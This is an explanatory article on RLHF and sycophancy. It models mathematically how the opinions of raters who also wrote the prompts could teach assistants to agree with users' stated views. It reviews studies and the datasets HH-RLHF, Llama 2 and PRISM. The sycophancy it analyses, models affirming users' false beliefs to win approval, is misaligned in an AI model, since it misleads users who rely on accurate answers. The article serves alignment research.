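# Whether the people who rate AI answers are also the users whose views the models learn to match

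## Why does it matter whether the rater is also the user?

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on human judgments, in which a person reads two answers to the same message and marks the better one. Assistants trained this way tend to agree with opinions that users express, including mistaken ones, and many researchers suspect that the judgments cause this. How they could cause it depends on who made the judgments and who wrote the message.

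Suppose a message reads, "I think people use only ten percent of their brains. Is that right?" One answer agrees, and the other explains that the figure is a myth. The rater (whoever judges which answer is better) picks the one that agrees.

If the rater wrote the message herself, the view it states is her own. She believes the ten percent figure and prefers the answer that matches her belief, so she rewards agreement with the user. A rater who wrote "I think the ten percent figure is a myth" and rated the answers to that message would reward agreement for the same reason.

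A stranger who believes the figure makes the same choice when he rates answers to the first message. With the second message, he will again prefer the answer that endorses the figure, even though it contradicts the author, so his ratings favor a claim about brains rather than agreement with the author.

A rater who knows the figure is false but picks the agreeing answer anyway can't be following her own belief. Perhaps the correction struck her as curt, or she thinks an assistant should go along with the person asking. She would probably side with whoever wrote the second message too, so her ratings favor agreement for reasons unrelated to what she believes about brains.

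The record is identical in all three cases: one message, two answers, and a mark beside the answer that agrees.

### From comparisons to an assistant

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Once a model can follow instructions passably, the procedure has three steps.

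1. **Collecting comparisons.** Raters see a prompt with two or more answers and say which they prefer. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for this, and to save money it usually had only one of them judge a given comparison. Some developers now use another AI model as the rater.

2. **Fitting a reward model.** This is a second model, which gives a numerical score r(x, y) to an answer y to a prompt x. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard method, the Bradley–Terry model. It takes the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ to be σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, while a lead of 0.85 points corresponds to winning about 70 percent of the time. Fitting means adjusting the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely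 as possible.

3. **Training the assistant against the scores.** The assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In the idealized case the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where β sets how hard the training pushes.

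The last step can amplify a small preference among raters. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and raters prefer one of them 70 percent of the time. The trained assistant will give the preferred answer 70 percent of the time if β is 1, and about 93 percent of the time if β is 3. So a mild tendency among raters to reward agreement could become a strong tendency to agree in the assistant.

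### Sycophancy, and three roles that people run together

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses "sycophancy" for cases where a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as the tendency to affirm a user's stance even when that conflicts with factual accuracy or sound judgment. The user may state the stance or imply it, for example by asking why so-called experts lie about climate change.

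The meaning of "sycophancy" has broadened since then. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found the word applied to flattery, emotional validation and softened criticism as well as to agreement. About 94 percent of the 106 experts they surveyed agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed a good deal about which behaviors count. They did agree that deferring to the user's position counts, and this is the behavior on which a rater's own opinions bear most directly.

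Sharma and colleagues measured that kind of deference in five AI assistants from 2023. They asked factual questions with and without a line in which the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The suggestion cut accuracy by up to 27 percent, and it affected Meta's LLaMA 2 most and GPT-4 least.

Agreement isn't always a fault, since users are often right. Shapira and colleagues therefore score agreement without regard to truth, and count it as sycophancy only when the user's view is false. The broader habit of agreeing with whatever view the current user states can be called user-matching. A model with this habit is right whenever its user is right, so the habit is hard to spot from any single answer.

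Using "users" for both the people who give feedback and the people the model then pleases hides the difference between three roles. The prompt author writes the message that the model answers, the rater judges the answers, and the end user uses the finished product, perhaps a year later and on another continent. One person can hold all three roles, as when someone clicks a thumbs-up under a reply in a chat app, but often nobody does.

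When Ouyang and colleagues asked whose preferences InstructGPT had learned, they distinguished between the contractors who rated answers, the OpenAI researchers who wrote the rating instructions, the customers who sent in prompts, and the people those customers served. These groups can want different things. For example, a customer may want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. The contractors also couldn't see the setting in which an answer would appear.

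Sycophancy is the assistant's deference to the end user, but in the training data a prompt author stands in for that user. Any account that starts from the rater's opinions therefore has to explain first how those opinions lead the assistant to defer to the prompt author, and then why it defers to end users.

### The early hypothesis

The idea that training models on approval would produce sycophants predates most of the evidence. Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, compared the people who train a powerful model to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can only watch how candidates behave in a trial. Some applicants are sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and the child has no good way to screen them out.

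Cotra attributed the problem to fallible evaluators, who sometimes approve of bad behavior because it looks good. In one of her examples, a financial-advice model wins approval by making customers money, so it learns to put them into Ponzi schemes whose returns look excellent. Perez and colleagues (2022) then tested existing language models for sycophancy by checking whether their answers followed the views users said they held. Sharma and colleagues credit both works with the hypothesis that flaws in human preferences drive sycophancy.

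A simpler version of the hypothesis is now common, in which raters reward answers that match their own beliefs, so models learn to tell people what they already believe. This is narrower than Cotra's worry, because an evaluator can fall for a Ponzi scheme without having a prior opinion about it. Shapira and colleagues call the first half of the simpler version, a rater's tendency to favor the answer that matches their own belief, self-agreement.

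Both versions are best read as history, because later measurements complicate the question of where the behavior starts. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models from five families, including base models, which have learned from text but had no preference training. They inserted a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how far it moved the model's answer. Every base model already shifted toward such claims, and shifted more when the source was a professor than when it was unreliable. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user merely objects was largely absent from base models but present in every model that had gone through later training.

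The models were fairly small and answered in single letters, so the result may not carry over fully to the largest assistants in open conversation. But it fits an older finding by Perez and colleagues, as reported by Yao and colleagues, that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this agreement.

Ratings are therefore unlikely to be the only source of agreement with a stated view, but they could still strengthen it or fail to train it away, and there is some sign that they do. Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score answers to prompts that contained a user's mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, answers that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. The reward models may have learned this from something in the ratings they were trained on, possibly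 self-agreement.

### What the reward model never receives

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer as input, but no information about who rated the answer or what that person thought about the subject.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects the ratings but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is one of its main examples, since developers pool everyone's ratings anonymously. The paper also proves that under ideal conditions, with unlimited data and scores free to take any value, the fitted scores rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule orders answers by how often each would be preferred to a randomly chosen alternative, averaged over all raters. When there are only two answers, the one that most raters prefer gets the higher score.

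A rater's private belief about brains thus affects the reward model as one vote among all those pooled for that prompt. The reward model can learn the rule "agree with the user" from these votes only if the raters' beliefs correlate with something in its input, most obviously the view stated in the prompt.

A rater's views match those stated in a prompt when she wrote the prompt herself, assuming she wrote sincerely, or when she happens to share the author's stated views. If neither holds, raters who favor answers that agree with their own views will reward agreement with the author on some prompts and disagreement on others. This is true even for a reward model powerful enough to guess a rater's opinions from the prompt, since it could guess correctly only where those opinions correlate with the views the prompt states.

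Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own prompts than when others rate them. A rater can side with the prompt's author without such alignment, as the third rater in the brain example did. She was responding directly to the author's stated view, which the reward model receives in full.

### Repeating the average opinion

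Suppose none of the raters wrote the prompts, each picks the answer that matches their own belief, and 70 percent of them know that the ten percent figure is a myth. The answer that calls it a myth then wins 70 percent of the comparisons, whether the prompt came from the believer or the skeptic. The reward model scores that answer about 0.85 points higher in both cases, so the trained assistant tells both users that the figure is a myth, which corrects the believer and agrees with the skeptic.

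If the proportions are reversed, so that 70 percent of the raters believe the false figure, the assistant repeats it to everybody, including the user who had it right. The raters' opinions have plainly made the assistant worse, but this isn't flattery, because the assistant contradicts the better-informed user.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example with higher stakes. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, even to students who need it. The raters here are users, but the majority's preference is still imposed on everyone because the prompts don't include the income that explains the disagreement. If students had mentioned their family's income when they asked, the reward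 model could have learned to treat the two groups differently.

Pooling can also produce an answer that takes neither side. Halpern and colleagues note that when there are more than two answers, the Borda count tends to favor one that no group of raters strongly objects to over one that a narrow majority loves. On a divisive subject, the favored answer may well be hedged and bland.

User-matching looks different from all of these. Shapira and colleagues stress that the bias they mean is a preference, conditional on the prompt, for whichever side the user has taken, rather than a general tilt toward one side of a debate. It can therefore show up on prompts that state opposite views of the same topic. One could check for it by asking the assistant the same question twice, once from each side. An assistant that has learned its raters' average opinion will give the same verdict both times, while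 one that matches its user will change its verdict to fit the side the user takes.

The remedies differ as well. If an assistant repeats its raters' opinions, a developer can recruit raters who hold other opinions or are better informed. If it matches its users because prompt authors rated their own conversations, the developer can have other people rate them. But if raters side with the prompt's author out of politeness, switching raters may change very little, because the new raters can also read the author's opinion in the prompt and be polite about it.

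## How can a rater's own opinion teach a model to agree with the user?

A rater who favors her own opinion rewards agreement with the user only when the user's message states that same opinion. How often this happens depends on how a developer assigns raters to prompts. The effect is easy to calculate in a small mathematical model made for this reference, with numbers chosen for convenience rather than estimated from data.

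### Two numbers and a win rate

Suppose a prompt states a view on a yes-or-no question, and a rater chooses between an answer that agrees with the view and one that opposes it. Let m be the chance that the rater shares the stated view, and let q be the chance that a rater picks the answer matching their own belief. If q is 1, raters go entirely by their own opinions, and if q is 0.5, their opinions make no difference. Values in between allow for other influences on the choice, such as tone, length or a misclick.

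The agreeing answer can win in two ways. Either the rater shares the view and follows her belief, which has probability qm, or she rejects the view but picks against her belief, which has probability (1 − q)(1 − m). The chance that the agreeing answer wins is therefore

W = qm + (1 − q)(1 − m).

The rater's belief is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, so the data reflect only an average over raters' beliefs.

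With q at 0.7, the formula becomes W = 0.3 + 0.4m. In author-coupled labeling, where the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, m is 1 if she meant what she wrote. The agreeing answer then wins 70 percent of the time, however common or unusual her view is.

In independent labeling, someone other than the user rates the answers, and m is the share of raters who hold the view stated in the prompt. Suppose raters split 60/40 on the question. The answer that agrees with the user then wins with probability 0.54 when the prompt states the majority view and 0.46 when it states the minority view. Raters favor their own opinions as strongly as before, but the effects mostly cancel out, and what remains favors the majority's answer rather than the user's.

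When raters split 90/10 on an issue, the more agreeable answer has a win rate of 0.66 on prompts that state the majority view and 0.34 on prompts that state the minority view. If the prompt authors come from the same population as the raters, nine prompts in ten state the majority view, so the average win rate is 0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.628, not far below the 0.70 of author-coupled labeling. Researchers can summarize such data as an agreeability gap, which is how often raters prefer the more agreeable answer minus how often they prefer the less agreeable one. Here the gap would be about 26 percentage points, even though no rater considered the author's view.

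So an average can suggest that raters favor agreement with the user when they are only favoring answers that match their own opinions. Prompts that state a minority view show the difference, because independent raters favor the answer that contradicts the user, while users rating their own prompts still favor the answer that agrees with them.

### What a lopsided pool teaches

A reward model that can distinguish majority views from minority ones will learn the majority's opinion from the 90/10 pool. A cruder one may instead learn to reward agreement with the user, which is easy to detect in an answer. A reward model that detected only agreement would fit the average win rate of 0.628 and score agreeing answers about 0.52 points higher on every prompt, including the minority-view prompts where the raters preferred answers that disagreed with the user.

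Halpern and colleagues point out that the comparisons cover only a sparse set of answers, prompts and raters, and the reward model must extend them to all the rest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) raises the same worry about data in which users are mostly right. Raters may have good reasons to reward agreement with valid claims, but the model may still learn a broader link between agreement and reward. If so, independent raters can teach a model to match users' views without intending to. This would be a failure of generalization, and more data from users with unusual or mistaken views should reduce it.

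There is better evidence for the simpler outcome, in which a model takes on its raters' leanings. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts from existing test sets, so participants were rating replies to other people's messages. The researchers trained separate models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. Participants rated tone and harm rather than factual or political claims, so these results support the prediction only by analogy.

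Raters' opinions also seem to carry over to models. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback shifted toward the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people. We would expect this shift if those groups were overrepresented among the raters.

Taking a majority vote among raters can make the lean toward the majority's view much stronger. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers do this and record only the winner. With three raters per comparison, the agreeing answer's win rate in the 90/10 pool rises from 0.66 to about 0.73 on majority-view prompts and falls from 0.34 to about 0.27 on minority-view prompts. With a very large panel, the majority's answer would win almost every time. Majority voting can't have this effect on author-coupled labels, because each prompt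 has only one author.

### Raters who side with the author

A rater might also pick an answer because it agrees with the prompt's author. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may prefer an answer that feels supportive or face-saving without sharing the belief it supports, and there is some evidence that raters do this.

To add this to the model, let s be the chance that a rater simply picks the answer that agrees with the author. The rest of the time she behaves as before. The agreeing answer now wins with probability s + (1 − s)W, which is higher than W whatever the value of m. If s is 0.1, the 60/40 pool's win rates rise from 0.54 and 0.46 to about 0.59 and 0.51. The agreeing answer now wins more than half the time on both sides of the question, so even a reward model that fits each prompt perfectly will learn some user-matching. In the 90/10 pool, s would have to be about 0.25 before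 the agreeing answer won more than half the time on minority-view prompts.

When the raters are independent, comparing opposite prompts can separate the effect of their own opinions from a tendency to side with the prompt's author. Suppose the same pool of raters chooses between the same two claims under two prompts that state opposite views. If no rater sides with the author, a claim that wins 54 percent of the time under one prompt also wins 54 percent of the time under the other. That claim agrees with one prompt and opposes the other, so the win rates for agreement are 0.54 and 0.46, which add up to 1. Any excess over 1 is the share of choices in which raters sided with the author. A preference for truth also cancels out, as does a preference for a certain style if the two answers keep the same style under both prompts.

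This method fails for author-coupled labels because the two prompts come with different raters. Each author favors the answer that fits her own belief, so the win rates add up to 1.4 even if no one picks an answer for the pleasure of being supported. A win rate of 0.70 could also arise if authors' beliefs made no difference (q = 0.5), but they picked the supportive answer for that pleasure 40 percent of the time and split evenly the rest of the time. Authors may enjoy hearing a claim confirmed even when they half doubt it.

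### What user-matching requires

A rater's preference for answers they agree with can, by itself, teach a model to agree with the user only if the prompt reveals a view that its author actually holds and the rater shares.

Even when people rate answers to their own prompts, it matters whether the prompt shows their view. If a user who believes that people use only ten percent of their brains asks, "How much of the brain do people use?", she may well prefer the answer that says ten percent, but the reward model can't connect her choice to her view because the prompt doesn't state it.

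In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested what preferences of this kind teach a model. They took questions from Pew surveys of American adults and rewrote them as chat messages that raised a topic without stating an opinion. For each of 13 demographic groups, they built pairs of answers in which the preferred answer argued for the group's most common survey response and the rejected answer argued for a different one. They then trained four models on each group's pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

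The models learned fixed stances. On questions where groups differed, a trained model picked its own group's most common answer about 41 percent of the time and another group's 28 percent. Before training, both figures were 29 percent.

Zhao and colleagues also tracked seven measures of sycophancy, using test prompts that gave no sign of the user's demographic group. The measures rose or fell depending on the group, and the changes largely cancelled out on average. No version of the experiment used prompts that stated opinions, so it can't show that stating them makes the difference. But the results fit the prediction that when a group's opinions shape its ratings of answers to neutral questions, the model learns to express those opinions rather than to agree with the user.

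When developers pay people to write prompts, the views in those prompts may be insincere. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, as working in a simulated user role. A worker who needs something to write may claim a belief she doesn't hold, perhaps to see how the assistant reacts. When she then rates the answers by her real views, she prefers the one that contradicts her message. If one in five stated views is insincere in this way, m falls from 1 to 0.8 and the agreeing answer's win rate falls from 0.70 to 0.62.

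Even a sincere author may no longer hold her view when she rates, because she has just read two answers and the one explaining why she is wrong may have persuaded her. People who write "I think this is true, but I'm not sure" are presumably easier to persuade than people who write "everyone knows this". An m of 1 is therefore best treated as an upper limit for author-coupled labeling, and it will be most accurate for firmly held beliefs.

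### Raters who partly resemble the author

Many arrangements fall between self-rating and rating by random strangers. A developer who collects prompts in several languages needs raters who can read them, and one who collects programming questions will probably want programmers to judge the answers. Community Alignment, another dataset that Bhattacharjee and colleagues study, has annotators from five countries. If a dataset like this sends each prompt to a rater from the same country as the person who wrote it, the two are partially coupled, meaning they are more likely to share opinions than two people chosen at random.

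Suppose two countries each supply half the prompts and half the raters, and 80 percent of people in one country hold a view that 20 percent hold in the other. If raters come at random from the combined pool, half of them share any stated view, so W is exactly 0.50 and self-agreement has no effect. If each prompt goes to a rater in its author's country, raters share the stated view 68 percent of the time and W rises to about 0.57. This holds whether the prompt states the view or its opposite.

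What a reward model learns from these labels depends on what else is in the prompt. If the prompt's language reveals the country, the model can learn the majority opinion in each country. Users who disagree with that majority will then get answers that favor its view, which is consistent with the labels, because the answer that agrees with these users wins only 38 percent of the time on their prompts. If only the user's stated view hints at the country, that view is the best available clue to what the rater thinks. The reward model then does best by favoring answers that agree with the user, so it learns to match users' views even though no one rated a prompt they had written themselves.

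Partial coupling can therefore look like siding with the author. It raises the sum of the win rates on opposite prompts to about 1.14, even though the raters here care only about their own opinions. Researchers can use that sum as a test only if the same people, or at least people from the same pool, rate both kinds of prompt.

### From win rates to reward scores

The model so far describes what raters choose. Shapira and colleagues prove results about how those choices shape the reward model and how the reward model then shapes the assistant.

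The analysis mainly uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that the first beats the second. If the first wins with probability p, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). The model is restrictive because it requires log-odds to add up across comparisons, and those of real preferences may not. For example, if answer A beats B with log-odds of 1, and B beats C with log-odds of 1, then A must beat C with log-odds of 2.

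Fix a prompt x, and let y₁ be an answer that agrees with its stated view and y₀ one that doesn't. Shapira and colleagues define the mixed-pair bias statistic as

B(x) = the average of ln[P(y₁ beats y₀) / (1 − P(y₁ beats y₀))],

where P is the probability across the population of raters, and the average runs over agreeing and opposing answers in the proportions in which the starting model produces them. If B(x) is positive, raters on the whole favor agreement on that prompt.

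In the illustration, every mixed pair has the same win rate, so B is the log-odds of W. For author-coupled labels, B is 0.85 whichever view the prompt states. For independent raters split 60/40, it is 0.16 on majority-view prompts and −0.16 on minority-view prompts. For the 90/10 pool, it is 0.66 and −0.66 respectively.

Shapira and colleagues prove that if the raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry form, the reward model's mean reward gap is positive exactly when B is positive. This gap is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of opposing ones. With unlimited data and scores free to take any value, the best fit reproduces every true win probability, so the score difference for each mixed pair equals its log-odds. Averaging the score differences over mixed pairs gives the mean reward gap, and averaging the log-odds gives B, so the two quantities are equal and therefore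 have the same sign.

This result involves log-odds rather than win rates, and the two can disagree. Suppose 80 percent of the agreeing answers beat any correction 70 percent of the time, while the other 20 percent are so bad that they win only 2 percent of the time. Agreeing answers still win about 56 percent of all mixed comparisons, but B is −0.10 because the bad answers lose so heavily. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any agreement win rate below 100 percent. This is a reason for caution about any study that counts only how often raters prefer the more agreeable answer.

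When preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry form, B may differ in sign from the mean reward gap. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers in which B is about 0.32 and the mean reward gap is negative. They also show that if all the true and fitted win probabilities on mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones are off by ε on average, then the mean reward gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)).

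With δ at 0.2, the author-coupled bias of 0.85 guarantees a positive gap as long as the average error is below about 14 percentage points. The 60/40 pool's bias of 0.16 guarantees one only if the error is below about 2.6 points. A reward model's error could easily be larger than that, so the theory's prediction is firmer for author-coupled labels than for a nearly balanced pool.

### Why training amplifies the gap

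The last step goes from the reward model to the assistant. When the training strength β is small, the factor e^(βr) that multiplies each answer's probability is close to 1 + βr, so answers gain or lose probability in proportion to how far they score above or below average. If p is the starting model's chance of agreeing with the user, that chance changes by approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (mean reward gap).

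The sign of the gap therefore determines whether training raises or lowers agreement. If the starting model agrees 50 percent of the time and β is 0.1, author-coupled labels raise its agreement to about 52.1 percent. Independent labels from the 60/40 pool raise it to about 50.4 percent on majority-view prompts and lower it to about 49.6 percent on minority-view prompts. Shapira and colleagues prove a version of this for averages over any collection of prompts. If agreement and reward are positively correlated on average, a sufficiently small amount of training increases agreement.

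Because of the factor p(1 − p), training can only amplify behavior that already varies in the starting model. If a model agrees with a falsehood just 2 percent of the time because it is confident of the facts, the same author-coupled labels raise that rate by less than 0.2 points. User-matching should therefore grow most on questions where the model started out unsure.

The effect of strong training is harder to predict because it favors the highest-scoring answers rather than the group with the higher average score. Suppose all agreeing answers score 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreeing answers have the higher average, so weak training makes agreement more common. At β = 1, the excellent corrections receive so much weight that agreement becomes less common than it was before training. This example follows a counterexample in the paper by Shapira and colleagues.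 A few very persuasive sycophantic answers can likewise make agreement more common even when the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

### The author-coupling conjecture

These theorems show what follows if B is positive, whoever the raters are, but not why B would be positive. Shapira and colleagues argue that if self-agreement contributes significantly, the bias should be strongest when the person who supplies the prompt also labels the answers, and weaker when someone else labels them. They therefore conjecture that "author-coupled RLHF yields more sycophantic rewards and policies than independent-labeler RLHF," where "policies" means the trained assistants.

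The paper doesn't test this, because its experiments use existing public reward models and don't compare models trained on the two kinds of labels.

The W model's assumptions almost guarantee that the conjecture is true. Moving from independent to author-coupled labeling raises the agreeing answer's win rate by (2q − 1)(1 − m), which is positive whenever raters lean toward their own beliefs and some of them don't share the author's. But one of those assumptions, that q is the same for authors and strangers, may be wrong. Someone who has to act on the answer to her medical question has a strong reason to want the truth, even if it contradicts her. A stranger paid by the comparison has less reason to care and may not check.

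Strangers may also favor the author's view out of deference more than authors favor their own out of self-indulgence, particularly on topics the strangers know little about. At least with these numbers, the effect would have to be large to cancel the difference. On minority-view prompts, raters from the 60/40 pool would need to side with the author regardless of their own opinion in about 44 percent of their choices to match the 0.70 that sincere authors produce.

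The predicted difference also depends on how common the belief is. For a false belief that only 10 percent of raters hold, author-coupled labeling raises the win rate of the agreeing answer from 0.34 to 0.70. For one that 90 percent hold, the increase is only from 0.66 to 0.70. Hiring independent raters should therefore help much more with rare errors than with common ones, because most independent raters share the author's mistake when it is common. Raters can also be persuaded by an error they didn't already believe. Sharma and colleagues found that independent raters sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one when the misconception was challenging.

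Popular misconceptions also make sycophancy harder to measure. The measure Shapira and colleagues use counts only prompts that state something false, so an assistant that repeats a popular myth to everybody will look highly sycophantic on prompts that state the myth. Testing it on prompts that state the truth as well would show that it isn't matching its users' views.

### What each design predicts

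The table gives the agreeing answer's win rate for each design, with q = 0.7. The averages assume that prompt authors hold the two views in the same proportions as the raters. In the row for raters from the prompt author's country, "majority" and "minority" refer to opinion within that country.

| Who rates the answers | Majority-view prompts | Minority-view prompts | Average | What the labels teach |
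|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author, always sincere | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Agree with whatever view the user states |
| The author, with one stated view in five a pretense | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | Agree with the user, less strongly |
| Independent raters, split 60/40 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.51 | Lean slightly toward the majority view |
| Independent raters, split 90/10 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.63 | Give the majority view, though a crude reward model may learn to agree with the user |
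| Raters from the author's country, split 80/20 there | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.57 | Give the local majority view if the prompt reveals the country, and otherwise agree with the user |
| Independent raters, split 60/40, who side with the author in one choice in ten | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.56 | Agree with the user, more so when the view is popular |
| Anyone, on prompts that state no view | None | None | None | Give the raters' prevailing opinion |

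## Who wrote the prompts and who rated the answers in the main datasets?

Whether raters' own opinions could have taught a model to agree with its users depends on who wrote the prompts, who rated the answers, what instructions the raters had, and whether the prompt writers meant what they wrote. Most of this information is in papers from 2022 to 2025. The models in the older papers are long out of date, but researchers still use the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, for example, used three of these datasets in 2026.

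### HH-RLHF

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic made HH-RLHF. The company hired crowdworkers through MTurk and Upwork, two online marketplaces for paid work, and gave them either a helpfulness task or a harmlessness task. A worker on the helpfulness task went through these steps:

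1. She wrote a message asking the model to do something, answer a question or discuss any topic that interested her.
2. The interface showed her two answers, which came from the same model or from two different ones.
3. She chose the more helpful and honest answer and marked how strongly she preferred it.
4. The conversation went on from the answer she had chosen, and she wrote her next message. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

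The same person therefore wrote the prompts and rated the answers, which makes this author-coupled labeling. Anthropic's detailed instructions told workers to ask whether an answer was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to "directly help me". Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that HH-RLHF asks crowdworkers to select the more helpful response "as if they had written the requests", which wrongly suggests that someone else wrote them. The findings of Bhattacharjee and colleagues from this dataset are therefore evidence about people who rate answers to their own prompts.

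Their phrase "simulated user role" is fairer, since many of the workers probably had no need of the help they asked for.

Anthropic judged its workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and it discouraged repetition. This rewards people for thinking up new things to say, whether or not they believe them. The company also sent its regular workers suggestions, such as pasting in an encyclopedia article and asking for a summary, or asking the model whether it had a family. Requests like these express no opinion. But workers could talk about whatever they liked, and Anthropic anticipated in its instructions that some would tell the model about a difficult personal situation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples and graded 18,060 that contained at least one claim by the user, so the data includes many claims, but it doesn't mark which ones the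 workers meant.

Anthropic told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to check facts and avoid rewarding false statements. A worker who doesn't look anything up can try to follow these instructions and still favor answers that match her own mistaken beliefs. If she believes that people use ten percent of their brains, she'll think the correction is false and reject the correct answer. Bai and colleagues didn't expect much fact-checking, and they report that workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

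When Anthropic first reviewed its workforce, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80 percent of the data. This limits what a reward model can learn, even when workers rate answers to their own prompts. Suppose all 20 held the same opinion on some question. Their prompts would state it and their ratings would favor it, so the reward model could fit the data just as well by learning that opinion as by learning to agree with users. The two would fit the data differently only on topics where workers took different sides.

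Two details of the procedure probably strengthen the link between workers' beliefs and the recorded choices. Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the worker reported only the weakest preference, and workers are less likely to be indifferent when their own opinions are at stake. In the last phase of collection, Upwork workers could also rewrite one of the answers, and Anthropic recorded the rewrite as the winner. In those cases, which made up less than 10 percent of that phase's data, the same person wrote the prompt, chose the winner and edited it.

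The harmlessness task, also called red-teaming, accounts for about 44,000 of roughly 162,000 comparisons. Workers tried to make the model misbehave and then picked the more harmful answer, which Anthropic treated as the worse one. They were rating answers to their own prompts, but they were often pretending in those prompts. Anthropic suggested telling the model that it had given bank-robbery tips the day before, or asking why it is important to cook pasta with machine screws. It wanted the model to reject these false premises. A worker who followed these suggestions would mark the answer that played along as more harmful, so her label would teach the model to disagree with her message. Mixing the two tasks could therefore hide what the helpfulness labels teach the model about agreeing with users.

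As a quality check, Anthropic also tried having workers review each other's conversations, including each choice between answers. Some comparisons were therefore rated by both the worker who wrote the prompts and another worker. The company found that agreement between the two was a poor guide to a conversation's quality, partly because workers who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement.

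Anthropic's researchers separately judged about 320 comparisons and agreed with the workers only about 63 percent of the time. The researchers may sometimes have disagreed because they hadn't written the requests. But careless clicks and different standards would also lower agreement, and a single overall figure can't separate these causes.

### Llama 2, PRISM and Chatbot Arena

Meta used a similar arrangement for its Llama 2 models, released in 2023. In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues report that annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers from different versions of the model, and marked how much better the chosen answer was. For helpfulness, Meta asked them to judge how well the answer fulfilled the request. It also ran a separate safety task with adversarial prompts. Meta gathered more than a million comparisons this way.

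Llama 2's annotators wrote prompts because it was their job, so the doubts about whether HH-RLHF's prompts were sincere apply to theirs too. Because Meta didn't release the comparisons, outsiders can't count how many prompts stated an opinion.

PRISM comes closer to recording what people think. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries and paid them £9 an hour. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves, in which they described their values and core beliefs in their own words. They then talked with a selection of 21 language models. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-scoring model continued the conversation, giving two answers to score at each turn.

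Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so participants had to use their own standards. In the survey, most participants agreed that a model should be factual and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. Scores for whether it should reflect their values averaged 54 and varied much more. People who care little whether a model reflects their values may also be less inclined to reward an answer for sharing their opinion, although Kirk and colleagues found that participants' survey answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for their choices in conversation.

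Participants chose among three types of conversation and were asked to complete two of each:

- In an unguided conversation, they could discuss anything. These tended toward recipes, travel and popular culture.
- In a values-guided conversation, they raised something important to them or that represented their values, such as work, religion or family.
- In a controversy-guided conversation, they raised something on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree.

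Opinions in the values-guided conversations are the most likely to be sincere, because participants were asked to give them. The controversy instruction required only a topic that divides people, so a participant could state her own position, pose as an opponent to see what the model does, or ask a neutral question.

Many people ask neutral questions. Kirk and colleagues found a cluster of near-identical prompts asking "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Each participant rated answers to their own prompt, but because the question states no view, these ratings can't teach a reward model to match its users' views. Each rating in PRISM links to a profile of the person who gave it, which would let researchers recover some of the beliefs missing from the prompts.

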